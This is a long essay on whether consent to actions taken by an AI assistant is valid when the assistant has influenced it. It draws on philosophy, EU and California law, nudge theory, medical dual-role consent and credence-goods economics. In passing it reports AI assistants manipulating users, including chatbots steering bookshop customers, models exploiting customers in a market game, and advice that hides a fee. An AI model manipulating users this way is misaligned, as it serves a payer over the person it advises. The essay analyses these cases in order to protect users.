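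Their account makes the recipient's conduct central, which raises the question of whether the same influence would matter less if it came from a stranger. Millum had earlier argued that a sufficiently powerful and illegitimate threat invalidates consent whoever makes it. If somebody threatens to beat a woman unless she gives $500 to a man who knows nothing about the threat, he should return the money when she asks. Millum infers that her consent was invalid even though he was innocent.

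But Millum also describes a woman whose attacker will beat her unless she gets a tattoo. She asks a tattooist to do it, and he can't stop the attacker. Millum thinks the tattooist may go ahead even though her consent is invalid, because that is the most reasonable decision for the two of them to reach together.

Kiener (2022), in *Consenting Under Third-Party Coercion*, objects that if the tattooist doesn't wrong her, her request has done everything that valid consent does. He therefore makes validity depend on the recipient's conduct. Coercion invalidates consent if the recipient exerts it, exploits it (by charging five times the normal price, for instance), or refuses an easy way to help the victim escape it. Consent is also invalid if a surgeon should have detected that an uncle was forcing a patient to donate a kidney and could easily have excused her, even if the surgeon never knew about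 the threat. Otherwise, the consent is valid even though the threat motivated it.

Others take intermediate positions. *Consenting Under Coercion* (Bajaj and Tomlin, 2023) defends partial validity. *Consent and Third-Party Coercion* (Gerver, 2021) holds that the victim's consent is valid if her options include everything the recipient has a duty to offer and nothing the recipient has a duty not to offer. This condition matters for advisers because setting out the reasonable options is a large part of their job. A tattooist may have no duty to mention other tattooists, but an assistant that Mara has asked for advice plausibly does have a duty to mention splitting her money.

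To test whether the source of an influence matters, suppose Mara watches a stranger's video instead of talking to her assistant. The stranger recommends the five-year account in the same words, with the same omissions, and she is just as convinced. She then asks an assistant that has never seen the video to open the account. Her decision is no more her own than when her assistant persuaded her, and her consent is no better as evidence of what she wants. If the assistant's influence was bad enough to take control away from her, so was the stranger's.

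The assistant that merely carries out the request, however, has no reason to suspect anything, and Millum holds that someone who is innocently unaware of a defect in consent does no wrong by acting on it. But the assistant that gave the advice has the whole conversation, so it can identify what it left out and correct the omission in one sentence before it moves any money. If it earns a fee, it also gains from staying silent.

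This suggests that influence from the recipient isn't necessarily worse for the person's decision, but it gives the recipient much less excuse for acting on that decision. The difference shrinks as an outsider learns more. If Mara pasted a transcript of the video into the chat, and the second assistant noticed that the video never mentioned splitting the money, it could easily tell her. Keeping quiet would then resemble the surgeon's failure in Kiener's kidney case. A system that both advises and acts can almost never use an outsider's excuse.

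Millum and Kiener are writing about serious threats, so applying their arguments to framing is an extension. Kiener's later book chapter on coercion and voluntariness lends some support to it by requiring recipients of consent to be able to justify both the influences they exert and those they tolerate while obtaining it. Telling Mara that a wording was found to get more approvals would be a poor justification for using it.

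### Two legal rules

Lawmakers in the European Union and California have written rules against some of this influence. Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act has applied since February 2025, and an AI system breaches it only if all of the following are true:

- The system uses subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
- These have the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
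- They cause someone to take a decision that she would not otherwise have taken.
- The decision causes significant harm to someone, or is reasonably likely to.

Under the European Commission's guidelines, the ban does not cover lawful persuasion, and harm can be financial as well as physical or psychological. The guidelines also recognise that a system may learn during training to manipulate people without anyone intending it, and so address a case that Faden and Beauchamp leave out by focusing on intention.

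Because Article 5(1)(a) requires significant harm, an assistant could use deceptive techniques on thousands of savers without breaching it if each of them ended up with a tolerable account. The article also does not settle whether consent obtained through a banned practice is valid. A company that breaches it risks a large fine, but a saver who wants her money back would have to rely on other law, such as contract or consumer protection law.

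California takes almost the opposite approach. The California Consumer Privacy Act defines consent as a freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous indication of a person's wishes, and adds that "agreement obtained through use of dark patterns does not constitute consent." A dark pattern is a user interface whose design has the substantial effect of subverting or impairing a person's autonomy, decision-making or choice. The state's regulations require symmetrical options, so a business can't offer only "Yes" and "Ask me later." The business's intentions are relevant but not decisive, and nobody has to show harm.

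But the rule covers only consent to the use of personal information. It could apply to a request for permission to let an assistant share someone's browsing history, but not to her agreement to lock up £20,000. The Act also exempts information covered by federal financial privacy law, which includes much of what banks hold. And its definition is written for an interface with buttons and menus, so a regulator would have to decide whether "user interface" includes a conversation that wears down someone's doubts.

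### What each position implies for Mara's transfer

Suppose the bank pays the assistant's developer a fee, the assistant doesn't mention it when explaining its recommendation, and Mara would have said no if she had known. If the company had reason to expect that she would have refused, Bromwich and Millum's account makes her consent invalid. Chwang would probably reach the same result, because Mara lacked an important fact about high-stakes advice, and so would Hanna, whose principle about more informative descriptions applies directly. Gelinas's defence of people who reverse their choices doesn't help the company. Director's doesn't either, because a fee isn't another way of describing an interest rate. The company should not have moved the money. By Millum's reasoning about the $500, it should also move the money back if Mara asks, even if it has to pay the bank's penalty for closing the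 account early.

If Mara would have said yes despite the fee, hiding it was still wrong on Bromwich and Millum's view, because it interfered with her decision. But it didn't control the outcome, so her consent was valid.

The positions differ when there is no fee, the assistant has mentioned every reasonable option, and she agreed only because of the word "lose". For Gelinas, her yes isn't invalid just because she would have refused under another wording, and Director would let the transfer go ahead. Hanna would treat her yes as irrelevant. But by the same reasoning, a no would also be irrelevant if another wording would have reversed it. Someone else would then have to decide what happens to her savings based on their view of her interests, which is very hard to accept when the money is her own. Chwang would ask the assistant to remove the word's effect first, and Yeo would object that "lose"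 may have misinformed her.

Neither legal rule would normally apply to a saver in the UK. If an assistant did the same to a saver in Germany, the wording alone would probably not break the EU's ban, because a somewhat unsuitable savings account is unlikely to count as significant harm. Hiding the fee would come closer to breaking it, especially if someone who badly needed the money lost access to it for five years. California's rule wouldn't cover the transfer.

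In the disputed case, the assistant could tell Mara before she answers: "Your savings would grow by about £4,920 in the fixed account, or about £4,100 with easy access if the rate holds." This corrects the impression that worries Yeo, and Director has no reason to object. If she then says yes, Chwang might accept her consent even if some other wording could have changed her mind, since he allows that a good-faith effort to remove that effect may be enough.

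## Testing whether a request is the person's own

An assistant has to find out whether Mara would have refused under another wording, whereas a philosopher can stipulate it. The assistant could estimate what she would have asked for without its suggestion, check whether she would choose the same thing if it were presented differently, or tell her about its influence and see whether she still approves. Each test can give a wrong answer, and none is worth the trouble for small purchases.

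### What she would have asked for anyway

The counterfactual test compares Mara's actual request with the one she would have made if the assistant had suggested nothing. Her actual request passes if the two match. Nobody can observe the hypothetical request, so someone has to estimate it from what she said before the advice or from what similar people ask for without advice.

Recording Mara's view first is the easier method. Researchers who study advice often use a procedure called the Judge-Advisor System, which *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) applies to advice from several AIs. People made a prediction and rated their confidence in it from one to seven. They then saw an AI's prediction and explanation, gave a final prediction and rated their confidence again. Before naming any account, Mara's assistant could likewise ask how much of the £20,000 she would be willing to lock away and what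 she might need the rest for.

If the answers are numbers, a simple formula gives the weight she put on the advice:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) ÷ (advised answer − first answer)

Suppose she first says £5,000, the assistant recommends £20,000, and she settles on £12,500. She has moved £7,500 of a possible £15,000, so the weight she gave the advice is 0.5. Experts can move just as far. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists made estimates with and without an AI's advice, and gave the advice an average weight of 0.51. They relied on it more under time pressure. The formula doesn't provide a threshold for deciding whether a request is her own, though, because giving half the weight to a good second opinion may be sensible.

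Recording a first answer can also change the final one. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) notes that people often revise their first judgements only partially after advice, and Rahman and colleagues cite research in which people discounted advice more when it was further from their own view. Recording £5,000 first would therefore give Mara some protection against a bad recommendation, but it might also keep her from accepting a good one. Carroll and colleagues give a more serious example of relying on early preferences. A therapy chatbot learns what its user, Charlie, wants at the start, when he endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. It then keeps encouraging those patterns, even though he might have come to question them.

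Mara may have no first answer to record. If she says she has never thought about five-year accounts, almost any specific request she makes later will fail the test.

### Why averages don't settle her case

The other method is to randomise, as in the bank trial suggested earlier, where some savers get advice and others see a plain table. This measures the advice's average effect well, but Mara's case raises a different question. *Statistical inference for the probability of necessity for causal attribution* (Zhang, Wang and Miao, 2025) illustrates the difference with a woman who develops diabetes after taking a drug for three years. A trial can show how much the drug raises the risk of diabetes, but she wants to know whether she would have stayed well without it.

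The probability of necessity is the chance that an outcome would not have happened without its suspected cause, given that both occurred. Even a perfect randomised trial usually gives only a range for it. For the bookshop, the earlier figure of 63% is the bottom of the range, because it assumed that the hard sell put nobody off. The top is 100%, which would be correct if the hard sell put off everyone who would have chosen a sponsored book with search, and everyone who chose one after the hard sell would otherwise have picked an ordinary book.

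Zhang and colleagues mention that some courts use 50% as the threshold for finding that a cause is more likely than not responsible. A court using that threshold could find that persuasion probably produced a particular customer's choice without learning whether that customer was an exception.

A recommendation can even lower average take-up while persuading some people to accept. The numbers here come from an invented example by Zhang and colleagues, with savers added. Half of a bank's savers are newcomers, and 40% of them choose the locked account after a recommendation, compared with 10% without one. The other half are experienced savers who dislike being sold to, so only 10% of them choose it after a recommendation, compared with 80% without one. Overall, the recommendation cuts take-up from 45% to 25%, and the bank might conclude that it pushed nobody into the account. But of 100 newcomers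 and 100 experienced savers who received the recommendation, 50 chose the account, and at least 30 of those were newcomers who would not have chosen it otherwise.

Dividing savers by age, income or experience can narrow the range, but it still describes people like Mara rather than Mara herself. The bank also can't safely ask a language model to simulate how she would have acted without the recommendation. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026), a study of shopping agents, cautions that simulated users are not reliable stand-ins for people in general.

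### Good advice fails this test

Suppose Mara had planned to put her savings with a firm that offered 5%, and the assistant told her that no deposit protection scheme covered the firm. She then asks for a protected account instead. Her request fails a test of whether she would have made it without the assistant, although the assistant should carry it out.

Kanwal and Tran suggest that the right baseline depends on the setting, so minimal intervention may suit some systems, while educational software might be fairly compared with a human tutor. Mara's baseline could instead be a competent adviser who earned no fee. Such an adviser would also have mentioned deposit protection, so her new request would pass the test. But somebody has to decide what this imaginary adviser would say about boilers and credit cards, and the result may depend on that decision.

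The test also passes some requests that it shouldn't. If an advertisement on the bus would have persuaded Mara to ask for the same account the next morning, even without the assistant, her request passes, though she has given the choice no more thought than before.

### Whether the choice survives a different presentation

In the reversal test, the assistant takes the decision behind Mara's request and presents it to her again with the options in another order, in different words, or after the best case for the alternative. She passes if she makes the same choice each time. People's answers also vary a little for no particular reason, so the assistant should repeat the original question at least once and count a change only if it is larger than her ordinary variation.

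The answers below are invented. After each presentation, Mara says whether she would lock up the whole £20,000 at 4.5%, and then how much she would lock up if she could choose any amount.

| Presentation | Would lock up all £20,000 | Amount she would choose |
|---|---|---|
| Original recommendation, with "lose £820" | Yes | £20,000 |
| Same words, easy-access account first | Yes | £20,000 |
| Growth of about £4,920 or £4,100, with no mention of loss | Yes | £15,000 |
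| Best case for easy access, including the boiler | No | £8,000 |

She still says yes with the new order and the new wording, but not with the opposing argument, so her request for the full £20,000 fails the test. The amounts in the last column are more useful because they show that she would lock up at least £8,000 under every presentation. The assistant therefore has good grounds to move that much and leave the other £12,000 where it is until she has thought about it. The amounts also show that the word "lose" affected how much she would lock up, which wasn't clear from her yes-or-no answers.

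According to *Why Context Influences Preferences Elicited with Willingness to Pay Less*, context has a smaller effect on the prices people state than on the choices they make. If an assistant first asks for a yes and later asks for a price, it could therefore mistake a difference caused by the type of question for a change of mind.

Testing the same person twice shows whether her answer changes, which most framing experiments can't show. *Framing* (Grüne-Yanoff, 2016) describes the classic disease problem, in which 72% of one group chose the certain option when the problem mentioned lives saved, and 22% of another group chose it when the problem mentioned deaths. Because different people answered each version, the percentages imply only that between 50% and 72% of people would have switched from the certain option to the gamble. But when Mara's assistant tests her twice, she could remember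 her first answer and repeat it to avoid looking foolish.

### Who should argue the other side

In the savings calculation, 155 of 200 savers said yes after a strong recommendation, and 95 of them wanted the account, so the probability that a yes came from someone who wanted it was 0.61. Suppose the test now presents each of the 155 with a good case for easy access. If 80% of those who want the locked account stick with it, and 25% of the others do, 91 people still say yes and 76 of them want it. The probability rises to 0.84, whereas a bare "Are you sure?" might leave it at 0.61. However, 19 people who wanted the account also back out.

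This test depends on the assistant making a good case against the account. Suppose it makes a weak one, and everyone who wants the account sticks with it, along with 90% of those who don't want it. The probability that a saver who confirmed wants the account is then only 0.64, but the assistant can accurately record that 149 savers heard both sides and confirmed their choice.

An assistant that earns a fee has a reason to write the weak version. The chatbots in the bookshop disparaged ordinary books without anyone telling them how, so an assistant might do the same to easy access while appearing to argue for it. Even without a fee, the assistant is a poor judge of its own work. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* notes that language models acting as judges favour their own output and longer answers, and that an answer's position also biases them.

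Mara could write some of the opposing case herself. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) cites consumer research in which people stated more stable preferences after a prompt to think about trade-offs or other perspectives. That prompt may work better on a page than in a conversation. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which an AI guided people's reflection on their own decisions. The conversations did harm, while a journal containing the same decision questions did not. Praise from the AI didn't explain the difference, since people who received a lot of it did no worse than people who received little. The researchers blame the pressure to decide, and recommend leaving any summary of the person's choices to the end. That suggests giving Mara a short written exercise she can finish without choosing anything.

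### When a stable choice is a bad sign

If Mara passes, her choice may be well considered, or the assistant may have entrenched it. Kanwal and Tran review evidence that people who have already invested in a failing course of action are more likely to persist with it, even when stopping would be better. After an hour comparing accounts and filling in forms, Mara might reject the case for easy access because she doesn't want the hour to be wasted.

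Carroll and colleagues describe an extreme case in which Bob doesn't want an AI to show him conspiracy theories, and wouldn't want it to even if he came to believe them. If the AI shows them to him anyway, he becomes a conspiracy theorist who always wants to see more, and who would want this even if he stopped believing them. He would still ask for more if someone reordered the choices, reworded them or argued against his request, but this stability would only show that the AI's influence had worked.

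It helps to run the test before Mara has put much effort into one option. It also helps to vary the original advice. Suppose the assistant recommends easy access first to some savers and the locked account first to others. If each group then defends whatever it heard first, the stability of its preference is weak evidence of what suits it.

### Whether she approves once she knows

In the later-endorsement test, the assistant tells Mara that it suggested the account, filled in the amount and chose the word "lose", and that the bank pays the assistant's developer a fee. It then offers to undo the transfer at no cost, and she passes if she keeps the account. If undoing the transfer cost her money, she might keep the account out of resignation, and the test couldn't distinguish that from approval.

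Kanwal and Tran include a version of this test in their proposal for AI systems that influence preferences. Their "reflective endorsement" condition limits how dissatisfied a person may be when she looks back and judges by the preferences she has by then. She counts as dissatisfied if she would prefer some readily available change to what happened. The result depends heavily on when she looks back. Mara might approve after a week, regret the account in its third year when the boiler fails, and approve again when it pays out. Kanwal and Tran evaluate at a fixed date for simplicity and suggest a longer window as an alternative.

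Regret can come from bad luck, so the assistant should ask whether the decision was reasonable given what the person knew, rather than whether it turned out well. People may also later reject something they truly wanted. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man most wants to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. If an assistant encourages him and he becomes one, he will hate it, so his desire fails the test even though it was his own.

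The more serious problem is that the influence itself can produce the approval. In the bookshop, most buyers who had kept their books still kept them after learning they had been steered, but they had also spent the session hearing how good those books were.

### "As judged by themselves"

The fullest discussion of this problem concerns nudges, which steer people through the way a choice is presented, without removing any options. In *Nudge* (2008), the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein said they wanted to make choosers "better off, as judged by themselves." A company that prefilled Mara's £20,000 could claim the same aim.

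In *Do people really want to be nudged towards healthy lifestyles?* (2016), the economist Robert Sugden objected that this phrase has two meanings. It might refer to what people would choose with full information, unlimited reasoning ability and complete self-control. But Thaler and Sunstein give no independent way to identify errors, and even choices free of error might depend on presentation. If customers who make no mistakes still take whatever food is at the front of a cafeteria, the manager can't decide what to put there by correcting for mistakes.

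The phrase might instead refer to people who admit that they act against their better judgement. Thaler once took away a bowl of cashews before dinner, and his guests thanked him. Sugden accepts such cases but thinks they are less common than Thaler and Sunstein suppose. Someone who chooses cake over fruit is more likely to defend the choice than to admit a mistake, perhaps by saying that her grandparents were fat and lived long lives.

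Sunstein (2017), in *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*, replies that many people do have clear earlier preferences. One of his examples is a professor who always meant to join her university's pension plan and is glad when it enrols her automatically. Others want help with self-control, and 70% of about 200 people he surveyed said they had some problem with it. He admits that a third group is harder. In one of his examples, a woman prefers a cheap health plan if that is her default, but would prefer an expensive one if that were her default instead. In another, Thomas, who is seriously ill, agrees to an operation if his doctor emphasises what he could lose without it, and declines if the doctor emphasises what he could lose by having it. Sunstein concedes that both of them will think they are better off whichever way they are nudged.

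Mara belongs in this group. If she would approve of the locked account after one conversation and the easy-access account after another, we can't tell from her approval which conversation she should have had. Sunstein still thinks the standard rules out some options, such as a plan that people dislike once they have it. To choose among the rest, he would investigate people's welfare directly or look at what informed people choose when they have to choose actively. Both suggestions are sensible, but neither relies on Mara's own verdict.

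In a second paper, *Better off, as judged by themselves* (2017), Sugden argues that Thomas's judgement depends on the context in which he makes it, so it can't determine the context in which he should choose. Sugden also doubts that Thomas will stay satisfied. Just before the operation, Thomas might look at a medical website that emphasises the opposite risks and wish he had decided differently. Both judgements are Thomas's own, so applying Sunstein's standard requires deciding which one counts.

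Sunstein's survey question about self-control began by saying that many people believe they have an issue with it, which Sugden points out is "a classic nudge in itself." Sugden would rather see how many people use tools that openly restrict them, such as buttons that lock gamblers out of their accounts. By that measure, a saver who goes looking for a locked account gives much better evidence of wanting one than a saver who approves of it afterwards.

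Sugden is right that approval can't be the final standard in a case like Mara's, but her disapproval may still work as a veto. If the assistant has done everything it can to make her like the account, and she wants to leave as soon as she learns about the fee, her reaction is good evidence against the transfer, just like a refusal after a hard sell. But the explanation she is given needs the same care as the original advice, because "we manipulated you" and "we suggested an account that suited your plans" could describe the same conversation and lead her to different answers.

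### If there was nothing to recover

A more radical objection is that Mara had no preference between the accounts before the conversation, so there is nothing for a test to find. In *The Construction of Preference*, the psychologist Slovic makes this point with a borrowed joke about three baseball umpires. One calls pitches as he sees them, another calls them as they are, and the third says they are nothing until he calls them. Slovic thinks people's values are often like the third umpire's pitches.

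His best-known evidence comes from bets. He and the psychologist Sarah Lichtenstein ran one experiment on the floor of a Las Vegas casino, where players considered two bets with chips worth 25 cents each:

- 11 chances in 12 of winning 12 chips, and 1 in 12 of losing 24
- 2 chances in 12 of winning 79 chips, and 10 in 12 of losing 5

Each bet is worth nine chips on average. Players chose the two bets about equally often, but when they had to name a selling price for each, about 88% asked more for the long shot. Even among those who had chosen the safer bet, 87% asked more for the long shot. Slovic's explanation is that naming a price draws attention to the amounts of money, while choosing draws attention to the chances of winning. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott set out to discredit the finding but reproduced it.

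Nobody tricked these players, yet they gave opposite answers when choosing and when pricing, which are both reasonable ways to ask what someone prefers. If Mara's preference also depends on how someone asks, there may be no "real" preference for the counterfactual test to estimate.

The objection has limits. Economists eventually eliminated these reversals in experimental markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency, so people can learn to be consistent, although Mara won't choose enough five-year accounts to get that practice. She may also have firm preferences about other things. Kanwal and Tran distinguish immediate wants from goals, long-term commitments and values. Someone with no view about savings accounts can be quite sure that she wants to buy a flat and never wants to borrow from her parents again. An assistant can check its proposed account against those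 preferences.

When a person has no existing preference to uncover, we can still judge how she reached her answer. A weighted coin makes a toss unfair even though there is no fact about which team deserves to win it. Similarly, Mara's preference can come from a good process or a bad one. Lichtenstein and Slovic's book *The Construction of Preference* describes people building preferences from whatever cues are available, including misleading ones. Removing a misleading cue improves the process whether or not Mara already had a preference.

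*Measuring Constructed Preferences* (Payne, Bettman and Schkade, 1999) proposes a "building code" for researchers who ask people to value things, with guidelines for avoiding common faults. Slovic reports a similar idea about informed consent from the philosopher Douglas MacLean. MacLean argues that if doctors help construct their patients' preferences, they should do it consciously and without dominating the patient, which takes more conversation than the usual disclosure of risks.

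On this view, the reversal test is part of how Mara makes up her mind. Hearing the best case for easy access gives her reasons that the original recommendation left out, which she can use to form a preference. A code of conduct for her assistant might require it to present that case, disclose any fee, and give her time to decide without pressure.

This reply works, but it leaves some difficult judgements. People can disagree about what a fair process includes, just as they can about the imaginary adviser. Slovic also suggests that a strong rationale may protect a patient from regret, so a thorough process could raise later approval even if the choice was poor. A fair process can also end in a bad decision. *Banishing the inner econ and justifying paternalistic nudges* defends a standard for judging whether people choose badly without relying on hidden, error-free preferences. Such a standard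 would help show whether the account is good for Mara, which is a separate question from whether the request is hers.

### Matching the test to the decision

| Test | Wrongly passes | Wrongly rejects | Cost | Decisions that justify it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual, from a first answer | Requests that an advertisement would have produced anyway | Requests based on useful new facts | A question or two before the advice | Most decisions involving a large sum |
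| Counterfactual, from a randomised trial | Individuals whom the advice moved, if the average effect is small | Individuals who would have asked anyway, if the average effect is large | A trial with many users, some of whom get no recommendation | Recommendations that a company makes to thousands of people, especially for a fee |
| Reversal | Entrenched choices, or any choice after a feeble opposing case | Close but sincere choices | Several minutes, and an opposing case from someone with no stake | Large decisions that are hard to undo, such as locking up savings |
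| Later endorsement | Approval that the influence produced | Good decisions that had bad luck | A full explanation and a free way out | Decisions that people can undo or will repeat, such as subscriptions and standing permissions |

The assistant can't collect a first answer after it has given its advice. For a five-year account, Mara's later approval comes too late to be useful unless the bank lets her cancel.

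Combining tests helps with some of these errors. A request that passes the first-answer test but fails the reversal test may come from an advertisement that Mara saw last week. The opposite result is harder to interpret. It suggests that the assistant changed her mind and it stayed changed, which happens with both good advice and entrenchment.

The assistant can ask her what changed her mind. If she says she hadn't known about deposit protection, anyone can check whether that protection exists and whether it matters for her savings. If she says people tend to spend money they can access, she is repeating the assistant's argument, and it can ask whether she has ever done this herself.

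## Separating the adviser from the one who acts

All these tests are easier to trust if someone other than Mara's assistant runs them. Someone else could also give the advice or take her consent. People tried versions of this separation long before AI, because human experts often advise on a decision and then profit from it or carry it out. Each version protects people from a biased adviser but also makes good advice harder to get.

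### Doctors who recruit their own patients

A doctor running a clinical trial may ask her own patients to join it, which bioethicists call dual-role consent. *When Is It Ethical for Physician-Investigators to Seek Consent From Their Own Patients?* (Morain, Joffe and Largent, 2019) examines three objections. The doctor's roles can conflict, because a researcher needs participants and a patient needs the best available treatment. The patient may not feel free to refuse someone whose care she depends on. She may also mistake the trial for treatment chosen for her individual needs, an error known as the therapeutic misconception.

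Patients tend to follow their doctors' advice about trials. *Changing patient preferences toward better trial recruitment* cites a survey of women who had attended a meeting about a breast cancer prevention trial. Among those who discussed the trial with their doctor, women advised to join were 13 times more likely to join than women advised not to. Part of that gap probably reflects good advice, since doctors would have advised women against joining if the trial didn't suit them.

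The usual remedy is for someone else to obtain the consent. *Strengths and weaknesses of guideline approaches to safeguard voluntary informed consent* (Dekking, van der Graaf and van Delden, 2014) reviewed eight sets of ethical guidelines on the problem. One of them, the World Medical Association's Declaration of Helsinki, calls for a qualified person who is "completely independent" of the relationship between patient and doctor.

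In practice, this person is often a research nurse, who may have recruitment targets and a job that depends on completing trials. The nurse often looks after the same patients, who may come to depend on the nurse too. The doctor or hospital usually chooses the independent person, and the doctor normally learns what the patient decided. A patient who would agree just to avoid disappointing her doctor therefore still has that reason to agree.

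Morain, Joffe and Largent think the objections lose force as a trial comes closer to ordinary care. One of their conditions for dual-role consent is that joining the trial would not leave the patient substantially worse off than ordinary treatment would. Menikoff, in *How Conducting “Usual Care” Research Might Affect Obtaining Consent*, replies that few trials may meet this condition. The trial that Morain and colleagues use as an example compared transplants of stem cells from blood with bone marrow transplants, at a time when 76% of such transplants already used blood. A patient might well want a disinterested opinion before accepting an even chance of the less common treatment. Trachtman (2019), in *Research imperative*, argues nearly the opposite, that an invitation from one's own doctor to join an approved trial may be the best care available.

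People who work in trials mostly want the doctor to stay involved. For *Physician-Investigator, Research Coordinator, and Patient Perspectives on Dual-Role Consent in Oncology*, Morain, Barlevy and colleagues (2023) interviewed 43 doctors, research coordinators and patients at one American cancer centre, and only one, a surgeon, favoured a ban. The doctors knew the disease and the patient, and coordinators admitted they couldn't answer every medical question. Nearly all the doctors and coordinators preferred to divide the work, with the doctor introducing the trial and a coordinator then explaining the practical details and checking that the patient felt free to refuse.

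Among other things, they also suggested presenting the trial as one of several options. One doctor almost never asked for consent on the day he or she first mentioned a trial. Going home gave patients time to think and let them blame a refusal on their family. Most of the patients interviewed had already taken part in a trial and thought highly of their doctors, so the study may have missed people who had felt pressured.

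This case suggests requiring someone other than the adviser to obtain consent. For Mara, the assistant could explain the account and the bank's staff could ask whether she wants it. This would be less convenient for her, and the person asking might not be able to answer her questions. She might also gain little. The bank wants her deposit, so its staff, like a research nurse with a recruitment target, have a reason to seek her agreement. The assistant would also have already persuaded her by the time they ask.

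### Experts who diagnose the fault and sell the repair

A driver who takes a rattling car to a garage usually can't tell whether it needs a new part, even after the mechanic fits one and the rattle stops. Economists call such services credence goods, because customers have to take the expert's word for what they need. In *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (2006), Uwe Dulleck and Rudolf Kerschbamer describe three ways experts can exploit this: selling too much, selling too little, or charging for work they never did.

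Their analysis shows that a diagnosis can be honest even when the same business does the repair. Suppose a small repair costs the garage £50 and a large one costs it £200. If the garage charges £90 and £300, it earns £40 on the small repair and £100 on the large one, so it earns £60 more by exaggerating a small fault. If it charges £90 and £240, it earns £40 either way and has no financial reason to mislead customers. In theory, customers who can see the prices and check which repair they received will prefer garages that charge like this.

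Real customers and sellers behave less reliably than the theory predicts. Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Matthias Sutter tested it in *The Economics of Credence Goods* (2011), a laboratory experiment with 936 participants. Letting customers verify which service they had received made little difference. Making sellers liable for solving the customer's problem helped much more. Competition between sellers lowered prices but made the market more efficient only when sellers were also liable.

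Field experiments have found the same temptation in medicine. For *Health Services as Credence Goods* (2020), Felix Gottschalk, Wanda Mimra and Christian Waibel sent a test patient who needed no treatment to 180 dentists, and more than a quarter of them recommended treatment. Dentists with spare capacity did so more often. In a 2014 experiment in Chinese hospitals, Fangwen Lu varied whether doctors could expect a share of what a patient spent on drugs. Doctors who expected a share wrote prescriptions that cost 43% more for insured patients than for uninsured ones.

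Language models can behave like the dentists. In *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (2025), Alexander Erlei put models in the role of expert in a similar market game, where they earned more than human experts did, at their customers' expense. When people could delegate the expert's role to a model and choose its objective, many chose one that included the customer's interests as well. Customers benefited only when they could see the model's objective.

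This case suggests a second condition, separating advice from profit. One way is to pay an adviser who sells nothing, but the customer then pays for two inspections because the second mechanic has to take the engine apart again. Britain banned commission on most new investment advice at the end of 2012, and a government review later found that people with modest sums to invest often couldn't afford the fees that replaced it.

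The other way is to equalise the margins. Mara's assistant could earn its developer the same small amount whether she chose the five-year account, the easy-access account or no account at all. The last option is easy to forget, but if the developer earned £15 from either account and nothing when she paid off her credit card instead, the assistant would have a reason never to mention the card.

### Victoria's ban on raising assisted dying

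The Australian state of Victoria lets terminally ill adults who meet strict conditions get help to die. If a frightened patient's own doctor suggested this, she could easily take it as advice to die. Section 8 of the state's 2017 Act therefore bars registered health practitioners from starting a discussion "that is in substance about voluntary assisted dying" with anyone in their care, or suggesting it to them. They may give information to a patient who asks. A breach counts as unprofessional conduct.

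The Victorian Department of Health (2024) reviewed the law's first four years and found no reports of ineligible people obtaining the substance. Little of this can be credited to the ban, because the law also requires three separate requests, assessments by two doctors and a declaration signed before independent witnesses. Changes to the Act were outside the review's scope, but the department recorded complaints that the ban keeps patients from making informed decisions.

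White, Jeanneret and Willmott (2023), in *Barriers to connecting with the voluntary assisted dying system in Victoria, Australia*, interviewed 32 family caregivers and one patient about 28 people who had sought assisted dying. They identified the ban as one of four barriers to finding a way into the system. One caregiver thought the ban was fine for educated people, "but what if you don't know that that's an option for you?" They recruited partly through groups that support assisted dying, and nearly all the patients gained access. The study couldn't include people who never learned of the option, and the ban may have harmed them most.

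*Too much safety?* reports that some clinicians feared the rule would make doctors avoid talking about the end of life at all, in case they seemed to be raising the subject. Some expected the rule to be hardest on patients with poor English or low literacy.

The ban on suggesting the option also doesn't stop doctors from arguing against it. The Department's review includes reports of practitioners with a conscientious objection pressing patients not to go ahead, and it notes that the Act sets no clear limits on dissuasion. A rule about who may propose an option therefore doesn't guarantee neutral advice.

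The Premier of Victoria (2025) announced on 18 November 2025 that parliament had voted to drop the rule. According to the Victorian Department of Health's *Upcoming changes to voluntary assisted dying*, the existing law stays in place until 19 April 2027, so in December 2026 a Victorian doctor still can't be the first to raise voluntary assisted dying.

Under Victoria's new law, a doctor may raise assisted dying while discussing end-of-life care, whereas previously the patient had to raise it first. Aroozoo, Florence and colleagues (2025) explain in *Voluntary Assisted Dying Amendment Bill 2025* that the doctor must then take reasonable steps to ensure that the patient also knows about treatment, palliative care and their likely outcomes. The law also adds a rule that practitioners who provide assisted dying must not be relatives or beneficiaries of the person who dies.

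The third condition is that the executor does not originate the proposal. Applied strictly, it would let Mara's assistant open a five-year account only if she had brought up the idea. That would break the circle at its first step, but it would also leave her £20,000 where it was, because she came to the assistant for ideas. Victoria's replacement rule would suit her better. The assistant could propose the account if it also explained the alternatives of an easy-access account, splitting the money and paying off her card, and what each option would probably mean for her.

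### Who could advise Mara instead

The conditions can be combined by using two systems, one that proposes accounts but cannot move money and another that moves money but proposes nothing. Mara would then need an adviser, and there are at least four candidates.

| Who advises | What improves | What can still go wrong | Cost to Mara |
|---|---|---|---|
| A second copy of the same model | It hasn't spent an hour recommending the account | It has the same training, so it may leave out the same options | A few seconds |
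| A different provider's model | Its training differs, and this bank may not be paying its developer | It may share habits common to most models, or earn a fee of its own | Giving her financial details to another company |
| A human adviser paid by the hour | The adviser can notice what she didn't think to mention | The adviser may know fewer accounts, or ask the same AI | A fee that could use up much of the £820 |
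| An assistant that lists options without ranking them | She has no recommendation to repeat | It still chooses the list, the order and the wording | Comparing the accounts herself |

The unranked list is the cheapest to build, and it resembles a milder version of Victoria's old rule. Mara would hear about her options, but nobody would tell her which one suits someone with an old boiler and a plan to buy a flat. If she finds the comparison too hard, she may pick the first account or the highest rate, and that choice would hardly be more her own than following advice. The list would also need a public rule for what it includes, such as the protected account with the best rate for each term, plus the option of paying off debt.

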